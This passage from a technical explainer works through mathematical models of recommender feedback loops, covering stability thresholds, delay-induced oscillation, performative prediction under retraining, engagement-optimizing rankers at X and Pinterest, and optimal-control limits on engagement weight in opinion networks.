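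How abruptly a recommender switches sides also matters. The user in Rossi and colleagues' example also has an anchor of 0.30, yet has two possible outcomes. Their recommender switches sides on even a tiny difference in click rates, so its response is extremely steep where the two sides are level, although it never stops showing the other side. A platform that switches this abruptly can have a much higher loop gain near neutral than one that shifts gradually, even if it reserves 5 per cent of its recommendations for exploration.

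### From random clicks to a differential equation

Lankireddy and colleagues model a recommender that, like real ones, has many items to choose from and learns from noisy individual reactions. Items and preferences are again lists of numbers, w and ψ, and the user's reaction to an item is the product w·ψ plus random noise. The recommender chooses items by softmax and, after each reaction, fits its estimate θ to all the reactions so far by least squares. Each recommended item pulls ψ slightly towards itself, but the recommender gives old and new reactions equal weight, as if ψ were fixed.

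The model has no anchor, but the pull of each item weakens over time, roughly as ρ/t after t recommendations. Lankireddy and colleagues justify the weakening by citing evidence that early experiences shape preferences most. The recommender's estimate also changes in steps proportional to 1/t, because each new reaction is a smaller share of the data, so ρ is the speed at which the user changes relative to the recommender.

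They then use a method called stochastic approximation to replace the random process with a differential equation. They write each update as a step of size 1/(t + 1) multiplied by the sum of three terms: the average change expected from the current state, random noise with an average of zero, and an error that dies away. The steps 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so the process cannot stall before reaching an equilibrium. The squares of the steps have a finite sum, which keeps the accumulated noise under control. In the long run, the random path therefore follows the equation that contains only the average change. For preferences, that equation is

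ψ′ = ρ(Wπ(θ) − ψ),

where W is the table of all the items and π(θ) is the list of probabilities with which the recommender shows them. Wπ(θ) is thus the average recommended item, which takes the place of tanh(az).

Time in this equation is the sum of the step sizes, which grows like the logarithm of the number of recommendations. Each unit of time therefore multiplies that number by about 2.7, so a user who has seen 100 items will have seen about 2.2 million after ten more units. The equation may correctly predict where preferences end up but be of little use for predicting where they will be in a year.

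Noise also helps to explain why unstable equilibria matter. Without noise, a process could stay at neutral forever, even with a gain above 1. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives theorems showing that, if there is enough noise, such a process has zero probability of settling at an unstable equilibrium. For example, suppose someone repeatedly draws three balls from an urn of red and black balls, returning each before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of the majority colour. A half-red urn is in equilibrium on average, but a small increase in the fraction of red raises the chance of adding red by 1.5 times as much, so the gain is 1.5. The urn almost surely approaches all red or all black. *Nonlinear Randomized Urn Models* (2013) finds a similar transition, from one attracting equilibrium to two separated by a repelling one, in urns whose drawing rule favours the colour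 already ahead.

In Lankireddy and colleagues' system with one user, the recommender's estimate of the user's preference is correct at any equilibrium. Its predictions are then as accurate as the noise allows, even though it never accounted for its own influence on the user. The user's preference may therefore have drifted even when prediction errors are small. At equilibrium, the preference also equals the average recommended item, so it can settle only at a weighted average of the available items.

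### Which equilibria are stable?

This system can have unstable equilibria, although Lankireddy and colleagues state in a theorem that all its equilibria are stable. With two items at ±1, an estimate that keeps up with the user, and no anchor, the preference x changes in proportion to tanh(ax) − x. At a = 4, this is positive just above 0 and negative just below it, so a user near neutral moves away from it.

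The error is in the Jacobian, the table of how each rate of change responds to a small change in each variable. A change in the estimate alters the recommendation probabilities and therefore what the user sees. The printed Jacobian sets these responses to zero, so the estimate still follows the user but the user no longer responds to the estimate. Without that feedback, every small disturbance dies out, and the theorem follows from the printed Jacobian.

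The missing entries come from the derivative of the softmax rule. When they are restored, an equilibrium is stable if the largest eigenvalue of

aW(diag(π) − ππᵀ)Wᵀ

is below 1, and unstable if it is above 1. Here diag(π) is a table with the recommendation probabilities along its diagonal. The expression without a is the covariance matrix of the recommended items. In plain terms, the loop gain is a multiplied by the variance of what the recommender shows, in the direction in which that variance is greatest. The relative speed ρ drops out, just as k did.

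Neutral users are vulnerable because they see a mixture of very different items, so a small change in the estimate can change the mixture a lot. The gain is low for a user who sees nearly identical items, because changing the mixture makes little difference to what they see. With an even mixture of two items at ±1, the variance is 1 and the threshold is a = 1, which matches the two-item formula at α = 0.

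Lankireddy and colleagues use the same proof for their version with many users, so that version needs the same correction. Their simulations and their theorem on when there is only one equilibrium do not depend on the proof.

### How cautious the guarantee is

That theorem guarantees a single equilibrium whenever a is below 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a list of numbers. The proof treats the equilibria as the flat points of a surface,

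h(y) = (1/a) log Σ exp(a·w·y) − ½‖y‖²,

with the sum running over all items. If the surface curves downwards everywhere, like a dome, it can have only one flat point. Its curvature in any direction is a times the variance of the recommended items, minus 1. Lankireddy and colleagues show that this variance can never exceed ‖W‖²/2, and the bound follows. A standard fixed-point theorem ensures that there is at least one equilibrium. Because the gain is then below 1 everywhere, the single equilibrium is also stable.

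For two items at ±1, ‖W‖² is 2, so the bound is 1 and exactly matches the true threshold. For the three items in their simulations, it is far too low. These are (1, 0), (0, 1) and a compromise between them, (0.71, 0.71). Again ‖W‖² is 2, and the guarantee stops at a = 1. But users who started from three different preferences still reached the same outcome at a = 7, and they reached different outcomes only at a = 8. (One sentence gives these values as 0.7 and 0.8. That must be a misprint, since the theorem itself rules out a split at 0.8.)

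Solving the equilibrium equation for these items puts the split at about a = 7.4. At a = 7, the only outcome is a preference of about (0.66, 0.66), close to the compromise item. At a = 8, this middle outcome is still stable, at (0.67, 0.67), but there are two more stable outcomes at about (0.94, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.94). Each new outcome appeared in a fold bifurcation, together with an unstable equilibrium that separates it from the middle one.

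The compromise item keeps the middle stable. As a rises, the recommender shows it more often and the two extremes less often, which reduces the variance. The gain in the middle therefore peaks at about 0.87, near a = 5, and then falls. An engineer who monitored only that gain would miss the split, because a gain below 1 in the middle does not show that everyone ends up there.

The guarantee weakens further as the catalogue grows. Suppose a platform describes 1,000 items with 20 numbers each and scales every list to length 1. Then ‖W‖² is at least 50, and the theorem covers only values of a up to 0.04 at best. A simpler argument covers a much wider range. The variance of items of length 1 cannot exceed 1 in any direction, so any a below 1 guarantees a single outcome, however many items there are. Lankireddy and colleagues point out that they could also tighten their bound by considering only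 the preferences that mixtures of items can produce.

Guarantees of this type are often conservative, though seldom by a factor of seven. In the setting where Grünter and colleagues' network splits at a recommendation of 0.78, their condition guarantees a single stable outcome up to 0.58. Meeting such a condition can show that a recommender is safe within the model, but exceeding it is not evidence that users will split.

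The value of a also means little by itself. Doubling the length of every item's list and of the user's list divides the threshold by four, so two platforms with the same a may be on opposite sides of their thresholds.

### Delay and the user who gets bored

The loop described so far reinforces a user's leanings. Satiation makes the feedback negative, as Dean and Morgenstern note of boredom, so the loop opposes those leanings. Negative feedback usually steadies a loop, but it can cause oscillation if the response is delayed.

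The satiation rule of Leqi and colleagues provides a simple example. Let the share of satiation that carries over be 0.7, keep λ for the enjoyment lost per unit of satiation, and suppose that the recommender shows an item h more often for each extra point of enjoyment. Let x now stand for the gap between current enjoyment and the level at which it would settle. If the recommender responds at once,

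x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) − g·x(t), with g = 0.7λh.

Each step multiplies the gap by 0.7 − g, so the loop is stable for any positive g below 1.7. At g = 1.2, a gap of 0.10 becomes −0.05, then 0.025, and continues to shrink towards zero.

Now suppose that the recommender works from figures that are one step old, perhaps because it retrains overnight:

x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) − g·x(t−1).

Solutions of the form mᵗ satisfy m² − 0.7m + g = 0. If g is above about 0.12, the roots are complex numbers and enjoyment oscillates. Each root has size √g, so the oscillations die out if g is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. One step of delay has therefore lowered the limit on g from 1.7 to 1. At the new limit, a full cycle lasts about 5.2 steps.

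At g = 1.2, the same gap of 0.10 leads to growing swings above and below the settled level. If enjoyment was at that level one step earlier, the gap runs 0.10, 0.07, −0.07, −0.13, −0.01, 0.15, 0.12, −0.10, −0.21. The recommender still shows the item often when the user has tired of it, and still holds it back when the user is ready to hear it again. In practice, the swings would stop growing once the item's frequency reached its maximum or fell to zero, and the recommender would then alternate regularly between showing the item too often and too rarely.

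Longer delays lower the limit further, to about 0.71 for two steps, but never below 0.3. With λ = 3, as in the earlier music example, g reaches 1 when an extra point of enjoyment raises the item's frequency by about 0.48. A recommender that was less responsive or updated more quickly would avoid the growing swings.

This is a familiar problem in engineering. In *Recitation 11*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Frazzoli (2010) analyses a simple system that is stable under negative feedback of any strength. Adding a one-second delay makes it unstable once the strength exceeds 2.26. Frazzoli also shows that a common approximation of the delay puts the limit at 3, so a designer who used it could choose an unstable setting believing it was safe.

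Delay has no such effect on the averaging user. A late response still pushes in the same direction as the original leaning, and if the gain is below 1, each trip round the loop returns a smaller push than the one before. The threshold is therefore a = 2 whether the delay is a second or a month. Delay matters when the loop opposes a change, so it is important to know whether an item's appeal grows or fades with exposure.

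The same mechanism can synchronise a population. *The hipster effect* (Touboul, 2014) models people who choose between two styles and try to avoid the more common one, but who notice a trend only after a delay. The population stays evenly mixed if they notice quickly, but if they are too slow, they all adopt the same style, realise it too late and switch together. Touboul's equation uses the same tanh response as the two-item loop, with the sign reversed. If everyone behaves this way and the gain is 2, this oscillation begins when the delay exceeds about 0.6 times the average time between one person's switches in an evenly mixed population.

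A user's memory can act as the delay. Curmei and colleagues simulated users who compare each item with a running average of past experience, and found that policies that pursued engagement harder produced more extreme oscillations. When this effect was strong, the rate at which users discounted past experience strongly affected the length of the cycle. A pull towards a baseline preference limited the oscillations without stopping them. Preferences also oscillated when the recommender kept showing the same item regardless of how the user responded. Cycles in a user's preferences therefore do not by themselves show that the recommender's feedback is causing them. An experimenter could test for this by holding the recommendations fixed for a while and seeing whether the cycles continue.

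## Recommenders that learn from the clicks they cause

In the two-item loop, a recommender that started with a wrong estimate of a user could make that estimate come true. A few lines of algebra in Rossi and colleagues' news model show how chance clicks can have the same effect.

### A reader and four counters

Write o for the reader's opinion, from −1 to 1, and p for the position of the latest article, +1 or −1. The weighted average described earlier is then

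o(t+1) = αo₀ + βo(t) + γp(t).

Here o₀ is the anchor, which is also the reader's initial opinion. The weights on the anchor, memory and news are α, β and γ, which add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability (1 + o × p)/2, so a reader with an opinion of 0.30 clicks on 65 per cent of positive articles and 35 per cent of negative ones.

The recommender counts the articles it has shown from each side and the clicks they have received. It first shows one article from each side, in random order. After that, it picks the side with the higher click rate with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε. If the rates are equal, it picks either side with equal probability.

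Rossi and colleagues assume that seeing a headline is enough to move a reader's opinion, even without a click. The reader therefore responds equally to articles from both sides, so any lopsided effect must come from the recommender's choices. Rossi and colleagues consider this assumption conservative, because readers influenced only by the articles they opened would add their own bias.

### The two long-run opinions

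Suppose the positive side stays ahead. The average article is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. In the long run the average opinion stops changing, so o = αo₀ + βo + γ(1 − 2ε). Since 1 − β = α + γ, this gives the first of the two outcomes below, and the same steps with the negative side ahead give the second:

o₊ = (αo₀ + γ(1 − 2ε))/(α + γ)

o₋ = (αo₀ − γ(1 − 2ε))/(α + γ).

With α = γ = 0.15, o₀ = 0.30 and ε = 0.05, these are 0.60 and −0.30, as in the earlier example. If the news is random (ε = 0.5), only the anchor term remains, and it equals 0.15.

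A reader at 0.60 clicks on 80 per cent of positive articles and 20 per cent of negative ones. Because 95 per cent of the articles are positive, this reader's overall click rate is 77 per cent. The rate is 63.5 per cent for the reader at −0.30, and 50 per cent under random news.

Most of these extra clicks come from changing the reader's opinion. If the opinion had stayed at 0.15, showing 95 per cent positive articles would have raised the click rate only to about 57 per cent. Of the 27 points gained on the positive side, about 7 come from matching articles to the reader and 20 from the reader's opinion drifting towards the articles. On the negative side, the recommender shows mostly articles that a reader shown random news would disagree with. That alone would have cut the click rate to about 43 per cent, but the drift in the reader's opinion more than makes up the loss. The recommender has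 these effects without modelling its own influence or planning ahead.

### How early clicks choose the side

Some readers can end up on only one side. While the positive side leads, its click rate approaches (1 + o₊)/2 and the negative side's approaches (1 − o₊)/2. The difference is o₊, so the positive side keeps its lead only if o₊ is above 0. Likewise, the negative side keeps its lead only if o₋ is below 0. Both outcomes are possible when the anchor lies between −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) and (γ/α)(1 − 2ε).

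In the example this band runs from −0.9 to 0.9, which covers almost everyone. A reader with an anchor of 0.95 is outside it. Even if shown mostly negative articles, this reader would settle at 0.025, and the positive side would eventually regain the lead. Rossi and colleagues also tried α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, which narrows the band to ±0.45. They ran 1,000 simulations at each anchor in a range, and the results matched the predicted limits very well.

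Inside the band, chance matters from the start. For the reader with an anchor of 0.30, the click rule puts the negative side ahead after the first two articles about 13 per cent of the time and the positive side about 41 per cent. An early lead can be reversed, and one simulation went from mostly negative articles to a lasting positive majority. But every negative article lowers the reader's opinion a little, which makes a click on the next negative article more likely.

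### What random articles cost

Showing more articles from the less-clicked side is the simplest remedy. For the same reader, the formulas give:

| ε | Long-run opinion | Drift from random news | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 or −0.30 | 0.45 | 77% or 63.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 or −0.20 | 0.35 | 67.5% or 57% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 or −0.10 | 0.25 | 60% or 52.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 50% |

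Random articles reduce the drift and narrow the range of anchors for which the outcome depends on chance. When ε exceeds 0.35, this reader can no longer end up on the negative side.

The price in clicks is high. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 removes 44 per cent of the drift, but it also removes 63 per cent of the extra clicks on the positive side and 81 per cent of those on the negative side. If D is the drift, counted as negative when it is downwards, Rossi and colleagues show that the increase in the click rate over random news is

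(α/2γ)o₀D + ((α + γ)/2γ)D².

ε does not appear in the expression, so adjusting it only moves the platform along a fixed curve. For a reader with a neutral anchor, the first term is zero, so halving the drift removes three-quarters of the extra clicks.

Random articles also cannot keep a neutral reader neutral. Because this recommender switches sides abruptly, the loop gain at neutral stays above its threshold for any ε below 0.5, and exploration only brings the two outcomes closer together. In the two-item loop, by contrast, lowering the exploitation parameter can bring the gain below 1. Random exploration also depends on readers averaging what they see, because random content can itself polarise people under biased assimilation.

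The model has a single reader, who is not influenced by friends, and two kinds of article. In later slides, Rossi and colleagues argue that its components are sound but that it is hard to validate or fit, because real platforms are much more complex and good data on the whole feedback loop are scarce.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

Most platforms use statistical models that they retrain on recent behaviour. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it thinks may default, which makes default more likely. The paper also lists recommendations that shape preferences.

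A one-dimensional example shows when retraining settles. It follows a model of watch time by Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Suppose a video's quality alone would hold viewers for q minutes, and each minute of predicted watch time adds b minutes, because the platform displays promising videos more prominently. Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the watch time just observed:

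f(t+1) = q + b·f(t).

The loop gain is b, where each retraining is one trip round the loop. Retraining converges if b is between −1 and 1, and the prediction settles at q/(1 − b). For example, with q = 2 and b = 0.5, predictions that start at 2 go to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approach 4. If b is 1.2 instead, they go to 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7, and grow without limit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let S be the sensitivity of the data, meaning that moving the model's parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data by at most S. Let C be the minimum curvature of the error measure, and let B be the maximum rate at which its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Repeated retraining converges to a single model if

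S × B/C < 1.

For squared error in one dimension, B and C are equal, so the condition is S < 1, as in the video example. Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 otherwise, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 with each retraining and never settles.

### A settled model and a changed user

Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. The video model is stable at 4 minutes. Its predictions there are exactly right, but half of that watch time exists only because of the prediction. Viewers' tastes may not have changed, since the video's prominence alone could explain the extra minutes.

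A model of changing tastes must let a user's current preferences depend on their past ones. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) does this by letting the data depend on their own previous state as well as on the model. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the new state is 1 + S × (old state) + S × (prediction), and the prediction is the old state. Suppose the state is the number of hours a week that someone wants to spend on crime dramas, and S = 0.4. The person would settle at about 1.7 hours without the prediction term, but settles at 5 with it. At 5 hours, the model has stopped changing and makes no errors, even though the user wants three times as much crime drama as they would without the recommender.

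Memory also makes convergence harder, because each change in the user persists while the model reacts to it. Brown and colleagues' condition for convergence is S(1 + B/C) < 1, or S < 0.5 for squared error. At S = 0.6, the hours in this example grow without limit, whereas they would settle at 2.5 if the user had no memory.

According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), practitioners stop retraining once updates to the model's weights fall below a threshold. The crime-drama recommender would meet this criterion, which measures only changes in the model.

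Hardt shows that successive models contain more information than the final one. In the video example, the prediction first rose by 1 minute and then by 0.5. The ratio of these changes is b, and subtracting b times the old prediction from the new one gives q = 2. A platform that kept its old models could therefore estimate its influence without an experiment, as long as q and b stayed the same. The estimate would be wrong for a user with a memory. In the crime-drama example, the ratio is 0.8, which combines the recommender's influence with the persistence of the user's own taste. Outside events would also make the estimate wrong, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) evaluates a learner against a target that moves over time.

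Hardt's main result is that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the model's influence is very strong, but the penalty does not remove that influence. With q = 2, b = 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the prediction settles at 6.7 minutes while viewers watch for 10, five times as long as they would from quality alone. The settled model ranks videos by quality if b is the same for all of them, but it may not if b varies. For example, without the penalty, a video with q = 2 and b = 0.5 settles at 4 minutes, ahead of a better one with q = 3 and b = 0.1, which settles at 3.3.

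In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) make no assumptions about how people respond. They prove that all "no-regret" learning methods produce a stable mixture of models. A method is no-regret if its average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. The result also holds when people remember earlier recommendations, for example when listeners' behaviour depends on every playlist a music platform has recommended to them.

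This is much less reassuring about users than it may seem. In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of the latest batch brings the prediction ever closer to a half, but the outcome flips between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo point out that the data may never converge if there are no restrictions on how people respond. They also cite worst cases in which a stable model has the highest error of any model on the data it produces.

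### When changing people pays

The retrained models discussed so far change people by accident. Hardt cites a 2019 paper on recommenders by Jiang and colleagues among the works that raised concerns about feedback loops amplifying a model's behaviour. A separate danger is that the objective rewards changing people, so a better optimiser changes them more.

This can happen even when the goal is only accuracy, as a biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows. Applied to clicks, the example might start with a group in which 70 per cent would click without any influence from the model. The model predicts a click rate of 50 per cent plus θ, and the prediction raises the true rate by a fifth of θ. Repeated retraining settles on a prediction of 75 per cent, which matches the resulting click rate. The model with the lowest possible error predicts 83 per cent, although the true rate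 is then only 77 per cent. Its error is lower because more lopsided behaviour is easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error from overstating the rate. So a system that accounted for its own influence would push people further than one that ignored it.

Planning ahead can give a recommender a similar incentive to raise engagement by changing users' preferences, as Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender did. How much this matters in practice depends on whether platforms optimise for users' next reaction or for their reactions over a longer period.

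### What production rankers optimise

Recommenders usually still predict users' immediate reactions and rank items by those predictions. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a standard design in which one neural network encodes the user and another encodes the item. The system compares the two encodings to find promising candidates, and a more elaborate model then ranks them.

X, formerly Twitter, has published part of its code. In xAI's *x-algorithm*, the "For You" feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the system released in January 2026 relies on such predictions instead of hand-designed features. The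 Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes an earlier published version that also used a weighted sum of predicted probabilities.

Leibniz-HBI doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that releasing part of the code will clarify how X's feed behaves, because Grok's role in setting priorities is unclear. But if the formula is as described, X's ranker resembles Rossi and colleagues' recommender in an important way, because both favour whatever they predict will get a reaction now. Unlike theirs, X's ranks many items, weighs several reactions and has far more information about each user.

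Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that recommenders' objectives have broadened from short-term signals to long-term engagement and retention. They work at Pinterest, where users save images called pins. Whether a user returns is hard to optimise directly because the signal is sparse, arrives late and is difficult to trace to a particular recommendation, so they looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether users return.

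They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted this increase. Lightly sampling many categories predicted a lower chance of it, after adjusting for how much each person had seen. One of the resulting rewards credits a pin with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, with more weight on the earlier ones. Live experiments showed gains in engagement and retention, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications.

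This is a longer horizon than the next click, but much shorter than the weeks or months over which tastes may change. Such a reward also credits a pin for any effect on the user's interests that leads to more saving. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier Pinterest system that trained its ranking on whether people later came back to pins they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited pins rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent, with larger gains over seven days than on the same day.

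Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise reward over a sequence of actions, is the closest counterpart to a controller that plans ahead. De Pasquale and colleagues say its use in recommenders is largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Wang and colleagues say it is difficult because it needs a lot of interaction data, it has to choose among an enormous number of items, and a reward designed for one part of a platform may not suit another.

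Large platforms have nevertheless tested it on real users. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement-learning policy with a greedy one-step policy in an experiment on 40 million users of a video platform. The reinforcement-learning policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and "long watches", of at least ten seconds, by 15.81 per cent. It planned only within a session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) targeted the long-term relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20 per cent of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed in late 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. On a live-streaming feed, where the aim was revenue, it rose by 38.64 per cent.

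Some platforms use reinforcement learning at scale, but ranking by predicted engagement remains the norm, and these rankings increasingly account for what happens later in the session or week. The greedy recommender in Rossi and colleagues' model is therefore a reasonable first approximation to most current systems. It is less accurate for systems that plan ahead, which could find ways to increase their reward by changing users that a greedy system would find only by chance.

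## Networks of users and the limit on the weight given to engagement

Most of the models so far treat users as if they never talked to each other. But people influence one another, so a recommendation can change the opinions of someone who never saw it. A recommender could account for this by considering the whole network when choosing what to show each user. Control theory has a standard method for this, but the method can fail if it puts too much weight on engagement.

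### How neighbours enter the model

The usual starting point is the Friedkin–Johnsen model (1990), which adds other people to averaging with an anchor. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, write a version with recommendations. A user's next opinion is

(1 − α − γ) × (average opinion of the people the user listens to) + α × (anchor) + γ × (recommended stance).

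The weights can differ from user to user, and people can be among those they listen to themselves.

Suppose Ana and Ben are influenced by no other users, and both have a neutral anchor of 0. Ana gives Ben's opinion a weight of 0.5, her anchor 0.25 and her recommendations 0.25. Ben doesn't use the platform, and gives Ana's opinion and his anchor 0.5 each. If the platform always shows Ana content at 1, her opinion settles at 0.33 and Ben's at 0.17. Had Ben stayed neutral, Ana would have reached only 0.25, so his response to her increases her drift. Anyone who used Ben as the baseline would estimate Ana's drift at 0.17, half its true size.

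*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, by Sprenger and colleagues, gives the condition under which such a network settles when recommendations are fixed. Every user must either have an anchor or be influenced, directly or through other people, by someone who has one. The paper also calculates how far a recommender could push each user. In this model, a more positive recommendation never lowers anyone's opinion, so the most negative and most positive recommendations give the ends of each person's range. If content runs from −1 to 1, Ana can end up anywhere from −0.33 to 0.33, and Ben anywhere from −0.17 to 0.17.

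### Choosing recommendations by their long-run cost

An optimal controller uses a formula that assigns a penalty to each moment. It picks the inputs that minimize the sum of these penalties over the whole future, which requires a model of how the inputs change the system it controls.

Mariano and Frasca design a recommender this way in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. Each user has opinions on several topics, and each opinion depends on the opinions of the user's neighbours, the user's anchor, the recommended stance, and the user's own opinions on related topics. The recommender's objective function has six terms.

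| Term | What it adds to the cost at each moment | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Minus the opinion times the recommended stance | EN |
| Polarisation | The square of the opinion | P |
| Deviation | The squared distance of the opinion from the uncontrolled equilibrium | D |
| Effort | The square of the recommended stance | EX |
| Mismatch | The squared distance between the recommended stance and the opinion | C |
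| Exposure | The squared differences between what neighbours are shown | F |

Engagement has a minus sign because it is a reward. It counts only agreement, although people also react to content they dislike. It is also larger for extreme opinions: a user at 0.9 who sees content at 0.9 produces engagement of 0.81, while a user at 0.1 who sees content at 0.1 produces 0.01. This gives the platform an incentive to make users' opinions more extreme, which the other terms have to outweigh.

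Mariano and Frasca prove that they do so if

λD + λP + λC > (λEN + 2λC)²/(4(λEX + λC)).

Each λ is a weight from the table. If the weights vary between users or topics, λEN is the largest engagement weight in the network, and the λC in the numerator is the largest mismatch weight. Every other λ is the smallest weight of its kind. A platform that set a very high engagement weight for a single heavy user could therefore violate the condition for the whole network. When the condition holds, there is exactly one best policy, and opinions settle under it.

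### Where the limit comes from

The formula is easiest to understand for one user and one topic, with a neutral anchor. If x is the opinion and u the recommended stance, the cost at each moment is

(D + P + C)x² − (EN + 2C)xu + (EX + C)u².

For a given opinion, the cheapest stance to recommend is u = (EN + 2C)x/(2(EX + C)). Putting this back into the cost leaves

[D + P + C − (EN + 2C)²/(4(EX + C))] x².

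The condition requires the bracket to be positive. The platform then scores worse when a user's opinion is extreme than when it is neutral, even if the platform recommends whatever suits its objective best. If the bracket is negative, the platform scores better the more extreme the user's opinion is.

With D = P = 0.5, C = 0.1 and EX = 1, the condition becomes 1.1 > (EN + 0.2)²/4.4, so EN + 0.2 must be below 2.2 and the engagement weight EN below 2.0. At exactly 2.0, the stance that minimizes the cost function is the user's own opinion, and the minimum is zero however extreme that opinion is.

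The limit depends heavily on the penalties for polarisation and deviation. If both were zero in this example, it would fall to 0.46, and if the platform also dropped the mismatch penalty, no positive engagement weight would satisfy the condition. The mismatch penalty gives less protection than one might expect. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), an earlier version of the work, has no such penalty, and its condition gives the same limit of 2.0 for these weights. In general, raising C from zero can lift the limit from 2√((D + P)EX) to at most D + P + EX, and both equal 2 here. The penalty discourages recommendations far from the user's opinion, but a recommender can make someone extreme while staying close to their opinion throughout.

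### Stable, but not where the user started

Now give the same user an anchor of 0.30 that pulls as strongly as the recommendations do, so that

x′ = (0.30 − x) + (u − x).

Without a recommender, the opinion would stay at 0.30. With one, the best policy brings it to 0.30 × (5.2 − EN)/(10.2 − 4EN).

| Engagement weight | Opinion settles at | Stance that holds it there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
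| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 2.3 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 4.05 | 7.80 |

Meeting the condition doesn't prevent drift. A weight just under 2.0 makes the user's opinion almost 50% more extreme. With a weight of zero, the penalties on effort and polarisation lead the platform to recommend almost neutral content, which halves the user's opinion. Only a weight of 1.67 keeps the user's opinion at 0.30, and the condition doesn't identify that value.

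Opinions don't diverge as soon as the condition is broken, either. In this example, for any weight up to 2.55, there is a best policy under which the opinion settles. Above that, the platform can always improve its score by making the user more extreme. The condition is cautious because it covers only whether extreme opinions would score well, and leaves out how opinions move and how hard extreme ones are to maintain. The anchor makes them harder to maintain, so the true limit is higher. If the anchor were a fifth as strong, the true limit would be about 2.04. The condition also leaves out the social network, so a platform could check it without knowing who influences whom.

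### Five ways to fail outside the limit

Mariano and Frasca construct five examples in which the condition fails and something goes wrong.

In one example, a best policy exists but leaves an unstable direction, a combination of opinions that keeps growing. The reward for engagement exactly cancels the penalties in that direction, so the policy does not correct it. The same thing can happen when users have anchors, as in a larger example with ten users and two topics. The policy includes a constant correction for the anchors, and the mathematics is consistent, but the instability remains. On one topic, the policy always recommends a stance two and a half times as extreme as the user's current opinion. The average opinion eventually doubles every 1.4 units of time, but the differences between users stay bounded, so monitoring only disagreement would not reveal the problem.

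In another example, the total cost can't fall below a fixed limit, but there is no best policy because every policy can be slightly improved. If the opinion starts at 1 and the recommender lets it fade at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, the total cost is −0.95. At a rate of 0.01, the cost is −0.995. Slower fading always brings the cost closer to −1, but if the opinion never fades, the cost jumps to 0.

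The cost function can also give no weight to opinions. In one example, the only penalty is for departing from a fixed rule that recommends stances more than twice as extreme as the user's own. Following the rule incurs no penalty, so it is the best policy, and opinions on both topics grow without limit.

The remaining failure occurs before stability can be checked, when the policy is calculated. The usual method combines a response to current opinions with a constant correction for the anchors. In this example, the anchors push opinion in a direction in which deviations neither shrink nor grow on their own, and no constant correction satisfies the equation for the best policy. The method therefore produces no policy to check.

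### What divergence means here

An opinion of 4.05 makes no sense on a scale from −1 to 1. It is possible in this model because opinions have no upper limit and the platform can recommend any stance, including 7.80. If the most extreme content available is at 1, the user with an anchor of 0.30 can never go beyond 0.65, whatever the engagement weight. With a weight of 3, the platform would do best in the long run by always showing content at 1, and the user would end up at 0.65.

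That is still a large drift, more than doubling the user's opinion. But the supply of content determines where it stops, and without that limit, optimizing the objective would have moved the opinion further. A designer can therefore take "divergence" in this model as a warning that the penalties meant to restrain the recommender no longer do so, but not as a forecast of anyone's opinion.

The warning applies most directly to a platform that plans indefinitely far ahead with a correct model of its users, which current platforms don't do. They may also have no explicit penalties for polarisation or deviation, in which case there are no weights to put into the formula. The condition is more useful for checking a proposed design than for predicting what an existing feed will do.

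Mariano and Frasca acknowledge similar limitations. In their model, the recommender has access to everyone's opinion on every topic. It also has access to the social network, the links between topics and the strength of the anchors, none of which change. In practice, a platform would have to estimate all of these from data. The penalties are quadratic, the policy has no memory, and the weights are fixed in advance. Mariano and Frasca suggest adding constraints on which recommendations are possible, and requirements for fairness, safety and variety.

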